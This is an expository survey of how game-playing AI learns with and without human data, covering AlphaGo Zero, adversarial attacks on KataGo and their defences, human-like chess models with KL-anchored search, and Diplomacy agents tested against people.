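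AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method, but started from human games and kept some features that engineers had written by hand. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. That was roughly the expected result, since Zero's rating of 5,185 against Master's 4,858 implies that Zero should win about 87% of games. Master's human priors may have lost it some games against Zero, but they did not stop it from beating leading professionals 60–0 in earlier online games.

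### What remained built in

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". It did without human examples and advice about strategy, but its designers still supplied a good deal:

- the complete rules, which let the search work out exactly what position each move would lead to and score finished games;
- a network that reads the board as a 19 by 19 image, with a structure borrowed from image recognition;
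- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game, which gives eight equivalent views of each position;
- the fact that swapping the colours changes almost nothing, apart from the points White receives for moving second.

The designers also chose the learning method and tuned the search. These are inductive biases, but most of them describe the game rather than how people play it.

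The method soon proved useful beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started from random play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Within 24 hours of training it was superhuman in all three and had beaten a world-champion program in each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess still cannot play Go well.

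### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

AlphaGo Zero seems to illustrate a general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that rely on their designers' knowledge. Researchers keep adding such knowledge because it helps in the short term. Sutton also warned against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, a standard that AlphaGo Zero only partly met.

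Sutton and David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, took the argument further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to rely less and less on human data and improve by interacting with the world, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*.

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Katherine Collins, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue for a different goal, which is to make AI systems "thought partners" that meet people's expectations and make up for their limitations. They say a good partner understands the person, is understandable to the person, and shares with them an accurate picture of the world. They propose building systems that keep explicit models of both the person and the task, and update them as evidence comes in. A Go program that plays unbeatable moves people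 can't understand would meet only part of this standard.

Sutton mainly asks what makes a system capable, while Collins and colleagues ask what makes it good to work with, so they are partly answering different questions. They still disagree about method. Sutton's argument implies that an agent should learn what people are like from experience, without designers writing it in. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer can play both sides, and a computer cannot generate a real person's reactions that way. Go's rules also define success completely, whereas someone asking for help with a decision may not know in advance what a good outcome would be. Collins and colleagues set out a research programme, which has no result as decisive as AlphaGo Zero's 100–0.

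### What people learned from the programs

People can still learn from programs that learned without them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, an open-source program that trains much like AlphaGo Zero. If KataGo's preferred move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100.

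The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so new moves were only about 0.09 points worse on average.

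To test whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did moves made right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would be less useful. These tests make pure copying unlikely, though a player could also score better by playing something close to a memorized move.

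*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, argues that the same data show only a minimal effect on human performance. A gain of 0.6 percentage points is small for a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains added up, they would be worth about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. This is a rough upper-end estimate, and it relies on KataGo's evaluations of the positions. The timing of the gains fits the arrival of the programs well, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

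Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried more direct teaching in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal workings that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then got better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to tell how widely this would work, and doing better on selected positions does not show that they would win more games. Still, learning without human data had not put AlphaZero's ideas beyond human understanding, though researchers had to do extra work to make those ideas teachable.

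### The strategy that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Self-play also left a serious gap in the programs' abilities. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It was therefore learning a best response to one opponent, and its training took less compute than KataGo's.

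The first attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another attacker against the protected version. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

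This attacker, trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo, won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the best human level. Even with 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker generally plays badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

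None of this contradicts the minimax argument, which protects a policy that has actually reached equilibrium. Game theorists measure how far a policy π falls short by its exploitability:

u(π\*, ρ\*) − min u(π, ρ).

The exploitability of a policy π is the score at equilibrium minus the lowest score that any opponent ρ can hold π to. If players take each colour equally often, two perfect players each win half their games, so the equilibrium score is 0.5. KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary games, but it won only 2.7% of its games against the attacker. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5.

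Self-play can miss such a weakness because any policy, good or bad, wins half its games against an exact copy of itself. Training corrects the mistakes that the copies exploit, but the copies may never build the kind of ring that would expose this weakness. No training run visits more than a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### Repairing the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions that featured the attack. More were added as online players found new versions. This amounted to putting a little human knowledge back into a self-taught program, and it worked against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others:

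| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repeated training helped somewhat. The attacker with an 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, but a different attacker still won 42% when the defender searched 65,536. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People could handle all the variations about equally well, but the programs had to learn each one almost from scratch.

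Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer tested whether the network's inductive bias caused the weakness. A convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because facing a single opponent of equal strength and identical reasoning may discourage exploration. They suggest training against more varied opponents.

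It is less clear that human games would have prevented the problem. Neither team compared otherwise similar programs trained with and without them, and games between good players may contain few such rings, since a competent opponent would not fall for the trap. KataGo also already had some hand-written knowledge, including a feature that marks stones vulnerable to a ladder. Amateurs can cope with the ring because, after one explanation, they recognize it in other shapes. Training on records of moves may not give a program that ability.

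## Chess: playing well while playing like a person

AlphaGo Zero only had to win, but a chess program that serves as a sparring partner or coach also has to play roughly as a person would, including some of the mistakes. Computers had clearly overtaken the best human chess players by 2005, and the usual way to make a program beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. Many players feel that this makes programs easier to beat but not more human.

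### Predicting the next human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested that impression. They counted how often a program chose the same move as the person in positions from games on Lichess, a free chess site. Stockfish, a leading traditional program, matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Limiting how far it looked ahead did not make it resemble weaker players, because the strongest version still predicted their moves best. Leela, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%, and copies saved earlier in its training matched weak and strong players about equally often.

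The researchers then built Maia, a behavioural clone with a network like AlphaZero's, but trained to predict human moves instead of winning ones. It has nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the Lichess average is about 1525), each trained on 12 million games between players of similar rating. At best, Maia predicted 52.9% of moves correctly, and each version was most accurate near the rating it had learned from. No program could get close to 100%, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

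Maia does not look ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small tree search, its predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, so it plays the move to which its network assigns the highest probability.

### Why a copy of a strong player is weaker than the player

A clone can play better than the people it copies. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in some position and the other 40% make eight different mistakes. A clone that always plays the most common move plays the right move every time. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note that, for this reason, the weakest versions of Maia seem to outplay the people they imitate.

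Clones of stronger players, however, play worse than the people they imitate. Maia1900, trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999, falls hundreds of rating points short of them except in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute for the whole game. In Go, clones trained on the games of top players have reached only a middling expert level.

The exception suggests that the cause is Maia's lack of search. With a minute on the clock, people rely mostly on intuition, which a network can copy, but with more time, strong players work out what would follow each move. Game records contain only the moves they chose, and Maia can't redo the thinking behind those moves without search.

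The natural remedy is to give Maia a search, but because a search looks for winning moves, it could make Maia play like Leela instead of like a person. Jacob and colleagues prevented this by penalizing the program for departing from human play.

### The KL penalty

The anchor policy, written τ (tau), is the human behaviour that the program should stay close to. Here it is Maia's probability for each move. If π is the program's new policy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from τ:

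KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The sum is over all possible moves a, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A policy that always plays the first move has a divergence of log(1/0.70), or about 0.36. One that always plays the third has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.00, because it always plays a move that people choose only one time in 20.

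Let Q(a) be the estimated value of each move. The program looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ).

The first term is the expected value, and the second is the penalty for diverging from the anchor. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much value the program must gain to justify each unit of divergence.

The solution is to multiply each human probability by a factor that grows with the move's value. Call this policy p:

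p(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z.

Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all the moves, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that p is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for Q(a):

Q(a) = λ log(p(a) / τ(a)) + λ log Z.

Substituting this into the quantity to be maximized makes the τ terms cancel, which leaves

λ log Z − λ KL(π‖p).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The total is therefore largest when KL(π‖p) is zero, which happens only when π equals p.

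Suppose the three moves have values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80, so the move people rarely play is the best. With λ = 0.1, the factors exp(Q/λ) are about 148, 245 and 2,981. Multiplying them by the human probabilities gives 104, 61 and 149, and dividing each product by their total of 314 gives the third row of the table.

| λ | First move | Second move | Third move | Expected value | KL(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
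| Anchor alone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.80 | 3.00 |

A large λ leaves the human habits nearly unchanged, and a small one lets the program choose higher-value moves more often. What counts as large depends on the units used for the values. If the values were 50, 55 and 80 instead, λ = 1 would have the same effect as λ = 0.01 does here. Designers of Diplomacy agents and language models use the same kind of penalty.

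### The anchor as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it explains the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The anchor is the prior, exp(Q/λ) takes the place of the evidence, and the new policy is the posterior. For the third and first moves with λ = 0.1, the odds are

π(third) / π(first) = (0.05 / 0.70) × exp(0.30 / 0.1) ≈ 0.071 × 20.1 ≈ 1.43.

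People favour the first move by 14 to 1, but the difference in value favours the third by 20 to 1, so the third comes out slightly ahead. λ controls how much the prior counts relative to the evidence, much as θ does in ridge regression. The parallel is imperfect because exp(Q/λ) isn't the probability of any observed data, but it suggests that λ should be larger when the value estimates are less reliable.

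A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Similarly, if τ(a) = 0, then π(a) = 0 however good the move is, because playing it even occasionally would make the penalty infinite. An anchor made by counting moves in game records would therefore rule out every move that nobody had played, including good ones that players had never had a chance to try.

Neural networks usually give every legal move at least some probability, but a tiny probability can have nearly the same effect as zero. With λ = 0.1, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, like AlphaGo's move 37, would need a value advantage of about 0.85 to match a move that people play half the time. That is most of the scale if values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

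### The penalty inside tree search

AlphaZero's search turns out to contain a similar penalty, although its designers arrived at their rule by a different route. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out the connection. As in AlphaGo Zero, each simulation starts with the move that has the highest total of

Q(a) + k × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)),

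where N counts all the simulations so far, n(a) counts those through move a, and k is the exploration setting. Let π(a) be the share of simulations that went through the move, counting one extra for every legal move to avoid dividing by zero. If there are m legal moves, π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (m + N), and the total becomes

Q(a) + λ τ(a) / π(a), with λ = k√N / (m + N).

This is the rate at which Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π) rises as π(a) increases. Each simulation therefore goes to the move that raises that quantity fastest, and the shares end up close to the policy that maximizes it. As the search gets longer, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the program relies less on the anchor and more on the values it has found.

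This divergence reverses the order of the two policies. KL(π‖τ) penalizes the program mainly for playing moves that people avoid, while KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a)) penalizes it mainly for avoiding moves that people play. A policy that always plays the third move scores 3.00 on the first measure but infinity on the second, because it never plays two moves that people do play.

The solution for the second order is

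π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with the number α chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-move example, the two orders give nearly the same policy at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the second gives about 0.23, 0.10 and 0.68, which puts more weight on the best move than the first order does. But at λ = 0.01 it still plays the popular first move 2.3% of the time, whereas the first order plays it about once in a trillion. Neglected human moves fade gradually under one formula and exponentially under the other.

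In principle, KL(τ‖π) also allows moves that people never play, because a move with τ(a) = 0 adds nothing to the penalty. But Grill and colleagues assume that every move has a prior probability above zero, and the search gives no exploration bonus to a move with zero prior probability.

Jacob and colleagues print the search's objective with a plus sign before the divergence, which must be a slip, and Grill and colleagues have the correct minus sign. With a plus, a program could get an infinite score by never playing one of the moves that people like. Jacob and colleagues switched to KL(π‖τ) for their Diplomacy agent because it was easier to analyse, and they found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

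### Stronger and more human at once

In the main chess and Go experiments, Jacob and colleagues ran ordinary tree search with 50 simulations per move, using a human clone as the anchor. The chess clone was Maia, and the Go clone was a network they trained on about 73,000 professional games. They measured how often the program predicted the human move, then played 1,000 games at each setting against the same clone without search, counting draws as half a win.

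| Setting of k | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: wins against clone | Go: moves predicted | Go: wins against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

The chess figures are for Maia1900 predicting players of its own level. A lower k means a weaker anchor. As k fell from 10 to 2, the program became both stronger and better at predicting people. At a k of 1, it won more than 90% of its games and still predicted people better than the clone it had started from. At 0.5, it was stronger still but predicted people less well than the clone.

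Strength and likeness probably rose together because strong players look ahead and the clone did not. If so, search should help more with players who plan more, and it did. The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For the 1900 group, it also added more in ten-minute games (1.7 points) than in three-minute games (0.8). But when the anchor is too weak, search starts correcting mistakes people really make, so play becomes stronger but less like a person's.

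The move values also came from human data. Maia's network had learned from games between people to predict who would win, so the search favoured moves that tended to work for players of that level.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia less human, but according to Jacob and colleagues, that search used settings meant for a standard chess engine. The improvement in prediction is small, and the strength results come only from games against the clone. Winning 92% of those games corresponds to a lead of about 430 rating points, similar in size to Maia1900's shortfall, but nobody tested whether the lead is as large against people.

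### Newer models, and the clock

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate networks with one that adjusts to both players' ratings. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts how long a person would think about a position, then runs simulations in proportion to that time. Since λ shrinks as the search gets longer, the anchor is weakest in the positions where people think longest.

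*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses no search. On a shared set of 884,049 positions, it predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search, 55.7% for Allie without it, and 52.0% for Maia-2. Improving the network evidently helped more than adding search, perhaps because the network learned to recognize where a person's calculations would lead. Maia-3 also uses the seven previous positions, which may reveal a player's plans.

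Monroe and colleagues conclude that playing well and being compatible with people need not conflict. They used the same network design in Maia-3 and Leela, and it made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. But the two programs learned different policies, Maia-3 from human games and the new Leela from self-play. The result shows that a useful inductive bias about the geometry of the board serves both goals, but it does not show that the same moves can serve both.

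Researchers had filtered moves made in severe time trouble out of the training data for all the Maia models so far. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and trained two models that differed only in whether they received clock information. This information raised accuracy only from 55.5% to 56.2% overall, but from 56.6% to 59.1% when players had less than 5% of their time left.

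The clock mattered more for reproducing human mistakes. In these desperate positions people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4% and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its rate fell to 9.0%. The model without the clock had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it was slightly weaker than people with time to spare and stronger than people when time was short.

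Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, attributes a larger gain of 2.4 points to the clock and another 5.2 to the last 20 moves. Otter reached 55.2% on games with longer time limits, so its score isn't directly comparable with Maia-3's.

Predicting the single most likely move is also an incomplete test. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to imitate individual champions, and they object that this test penalizes natural variation. If a player chooses one opening 60% of the time and another 40%, a program that always picks the first scores better than one that mixes them as the player does. They propose comparing the program's overall pattern of play with the player's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that is symmetric and stays finite when one distribution contains zeros.

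In the earlier experiments by Jacob and colleagues, search improved prediction and also raised the probability that the program gave to the move a person actually played. For Maia1900 at the best setting, the geometric mean of this probability rose from about 23.7% to 24.2%. *Matilda* (2026) takes the values from a chess engine instead of a human-trained network, and learns how to use the engine's findings to reorder the moves suggested by a model of human play.

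### A strong player with a weak partner

A human model can also help a program that doesn't play like a person. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied chess as a team game in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners cannot consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that in this game he often picks a slightly worse option because it suits his partner better.

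Both teams had the weakest Maia as their junior partner. One team's senior was Leela, and the other's was one of three new designs:

- The tree agent is Maia itself with a tree search added, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
- The expector looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and averages over who might make them, using models of the other players.
- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

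| Senior partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | about 56% | 4.5% to 12.5% |
| Maia without search | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three designs were far weaker than Leela on their own but beat it as partners. Being weak and similar to the junior was not enough, since plain Maia made a terrible senior. In tag-team games, each of the expector's own moves lowered its winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior lost 4.21. The expector's gains from its partner's moves and its opponents' mistakes outweighed the loss from its own slightly weaker moves.

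Some of that gain came from hindering the opposing junior. A version of the expector that only set traps for it scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own junior scored 57.0%.

The benefit also depended on a suitable model of the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the junior with clones of 23 individual Lichess players, an expector using a generic Maia still won, with a median score of 53.3%. But when the junior was a weakened Stockfish, about as strong as the weakest Maia but with a very different style, the expector designed for Maia scored only 44%. Every junior in these experiments was a program, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with a human partner.

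## Diplomacy: one game learned with and without human data

In Diplomacy, players rely on help from opponents they may later attack. The game allows an unusually direct test of the value of human data. Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory (now Meta's) trained some agents without human data, some with human data only as a starting point, and some with human data as a permanent anchor.

### Rules that push players to cooperate

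In Diplomacy, seven players command the powers of early twentieth-century Europe on a map of 75 provinces. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 provinces that are supply centres. Everyone starts with three or four units, which are armies or fleets. Each turn, the players write an order for each of their units and then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help an army cross water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the full game, players negotiate in private before writing their orders. In no-press Diplomacy they cannot talk, so they can signal their plans only through their orders.

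In Diplomacy, one unit attacking one defender fails, but an attacker with one supporter succeeds. The support counts only if it matches the attacker's exact move. Suppose France and Germany both border an enemy province. Either can attack with the other's support. If both attack alone, neither gets in, and if both offer support, neither moves. As with the dropped phone call, either plan works, but only if both players choose the same one.

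If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. For example, if the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the leader gets 100/238, or 42%. An equal share is 1/7, or about 14.3%. Diplomacy is zero-sum because the seven scores always add up to 100%, but the minimax guarantee applies only to games with two players, and in a seven-player game the others can combine against one.

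### Learning from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, with one network to propose actions and another to evaluate positions. An action is a set of orders for all of a player's units, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ to choose from. On each turn, DORA took a small set of proposed actions for every player, looked one turn ahead, and calculated an approximate equilibrium among them. It then trained the first network to propose the equilibrium actions and the second to predict their value.

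This calculation included only actions that the network proposed, so DORA also tried variations to find good actions the network had missed. It took a promising action, picked a spot on the map and changed the orders of the units around it. This worked much better than trying random orders, because units close together usually need to coordinate. The preference for local changes is an inductive bias about the game, not about people.

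The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. Five top players, including the highest-ranked on the site webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for an overall average of 87%. Some of that was luck, since DORA chooses at random among several good actions. To correct for this, the researchers compared the action DORA drew each turn with the average of those it might have drawn, and subtracted the difference. The corrected score was 78%, still far above an even result.

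Like KataGo, this superhuman agent could be exploited. An attacker trained specifically against it won 90.5% of games. But the agent clearly did not need human data to beat people at the two-player game.

### Strong among its own copies

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA for seven players. They compared agents by placing one copy of an agent among six copies of another, and then reversing the roles. SearchBot, an earlier agent, looked one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. DNVI-NPU started from human play and then improved by self-play.

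| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six DNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when a single copy played against six copies of the other. A difference in skill alone would not produce this pattern, because the stronger agent should score well above 14.3% even when outnumbered.

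The most informative comparison was between two DORAs trained by the same method from different random starts. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% in the reverse match. Each run had apparently settled on its own conventions about whom to ally with, who attacks and who supports. If those conventions came down to ten independent choices between two equally good options, there would be 1,024 possible sets, and two runs would agree on all ten about one time in a thousand.

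The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not identify the conventions, and no theorem guarantees that this kind of training reaches an equilibrium with seven players. Still, being outnumbered doesn't alone explain the low scores, since DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

### Why a human starting point wears off

Starting from human play and improving it through self-play may not be enough. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this with DNVI (deep Nash value iteration), whose two networks first learned from human games and then kept changing during self-play. In DNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), the original human-trained network supplied all the actions considered during self-play, and the agent used its updated proposals only after training.

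| Training updates | DNVI among six SearchBots | DNVI-NPU among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | – | 36.3% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| 300,000 | 18.6% | 28.4% |

More practice made both agents worse at playing with SearchBot, although DNVI's decline is within the margin of error. Restricting the proposals and stopping early both helped. The starting policy affects where training begins, but the reward depends only on results against copies. If all seven copies abandon a human habit together, none of them loses anything by it, so the reward gives them no incentive to return to it.

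The change also showed in their moves. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave, and DNVI-NPU only 37.8%. An agent stays close to human conventions only if the human policy keeps influencing training after the first game.

### An anchor for every player

Jacob and colleagues built this influence into the search with an algorithm called piKL-hedge. It assumes that each player i wants a high reward but also stays close to a human anchor policy τᵢ. The player's adjusted reward is

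uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where πᵢ is the player's own policy and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. This is the penalty from the chess section, with one complication. The value of an action now depends on what six other people do at the same moment, and their best actions depend on this player's. The algorithm therefore works towards an answer in rounds:

1. A network trained on human games suggests up to 30 likely actions for each player. Its probabilities also serve as the anchor.
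2. Each simulated player draws an action a with a probability proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)].
3. A second network estimates how good the resulting position is for each player. The algorithm then updates Q(a), the average reward that each action would have earned against the others' choices so far.
4. After many rounds, each player's final policy is the average of the policies they used along the way.

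The number κ makes the early rounds more random and shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the expression in step 2 becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as in chess. Without the anchor, the procedure is a standard method called hedge.

The French and German attack shows how an anchor can select a convention. Suppose a successful joint attack is worth 1 and a failed one 0. In human games, France attacks 80% of the time in this position and Germany supports 80% of the time. If they choose independently, they match with probability

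0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Let p be the probability that each plays their usual role. Attacking is worth p to France, because it succeeds when Germany supports, and supporting is worth 1 − p. Germany faces the same choice in reverse. At the solution,

p / (1 − p) = (0.8 / 0.2) × exp((2p − 1) / λ).

With λ = 0.5, the only solution is p ≈ 0.96, and the attack succeeds about 93% of the time, so a loose human habit has become a fairly reliable convention. With λ = 0.1, there is a second stable solution in which Germany nearly always attacks and France supports. A weak anchor still favours the human convention, but the players can also settle on the opposite one.

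Jacob and colleagues tested the search on real games. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as a behavioural clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With a lighter anchor, λ = 0.001, it beat the same search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy at predicting human orders. In chess and Go, the best settings had predicted people better than the clone did, but in Diplomacy they only matched it.

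### Different people, different λ

People differ in how closely they follow habit. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values and called the result DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In each round of the search, every simulated player draws λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A higher value represents someone who relies more on what people usually do and less on calculation.

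Suppose people choose a familiar action 80% of the time, but an alternative is worth 0.05 more. A player with λ = 0.1 chooses the familiar action about 71% of the time, and one with λ = 0.01 about 3% of the time. The other two players almost never choose it. The average across the four players is 18%, so the agent still prepares for the familiar action even though it isn't the best one. The mixture also leaves more room for large mistakes than a single intermediate λ would.

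The agent uses this whole range to predict the other players but chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, so that it can anticipate people's habits without copying all of them. The other players do not know this, so the search models them as responding to an agent whose λ could be anywhere in the range. On the first turn, the agent instead uses λ = 0.01 for itself and higher values for the others, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

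The researchers went further with BRBot, an agent trained to score as high as possible against pure clones. They built it by setting λ to zero for one player and practically to infinity for the other six. They saw two weaknesses in this approach. Clones make bad mistakes more often than people do, so BRBot may rely on mistakes that human opponents won't make. It may also learn to exploit quirks of the clone that people don't share.

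Their main agent, Diplodocus, used DORA's training method but replaced its equilibrium search with DiL-piKL. The anchor stayed fixed during training. The Diplodocus-Low version trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. As training went on, Diplodocus-High scored more against human-like agents while still predicting human moves well, whereas DORA and DNVI drifted away from human play.

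### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested each agent in games whose players they drew at random from a varied group of programs. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and four agents played 50 games each. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which. The organizers paid the people by the hour so that they had no reason to collude for a prize.

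| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Rating rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% | – | – |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DNVI | 15% | – | – |
| HedgeBot (human-trained networks, search without an anchor) | 14% | – | – |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ± figures are standard errors, which are about 1 point for the scores among programs. SearchBot and two other older agents scored between 6% and 9% among programs. The ranking covers participants who played at least five games, and it adjusts for their opponents and the countries they played.

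DORA had beaten the best people in the two-player game, but here it did about as well as an average participant. Diplodocus scored twice as much. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DORA's result was poor for a superhuman method, but it suggests that agents can learn some useful tactics without any human data.

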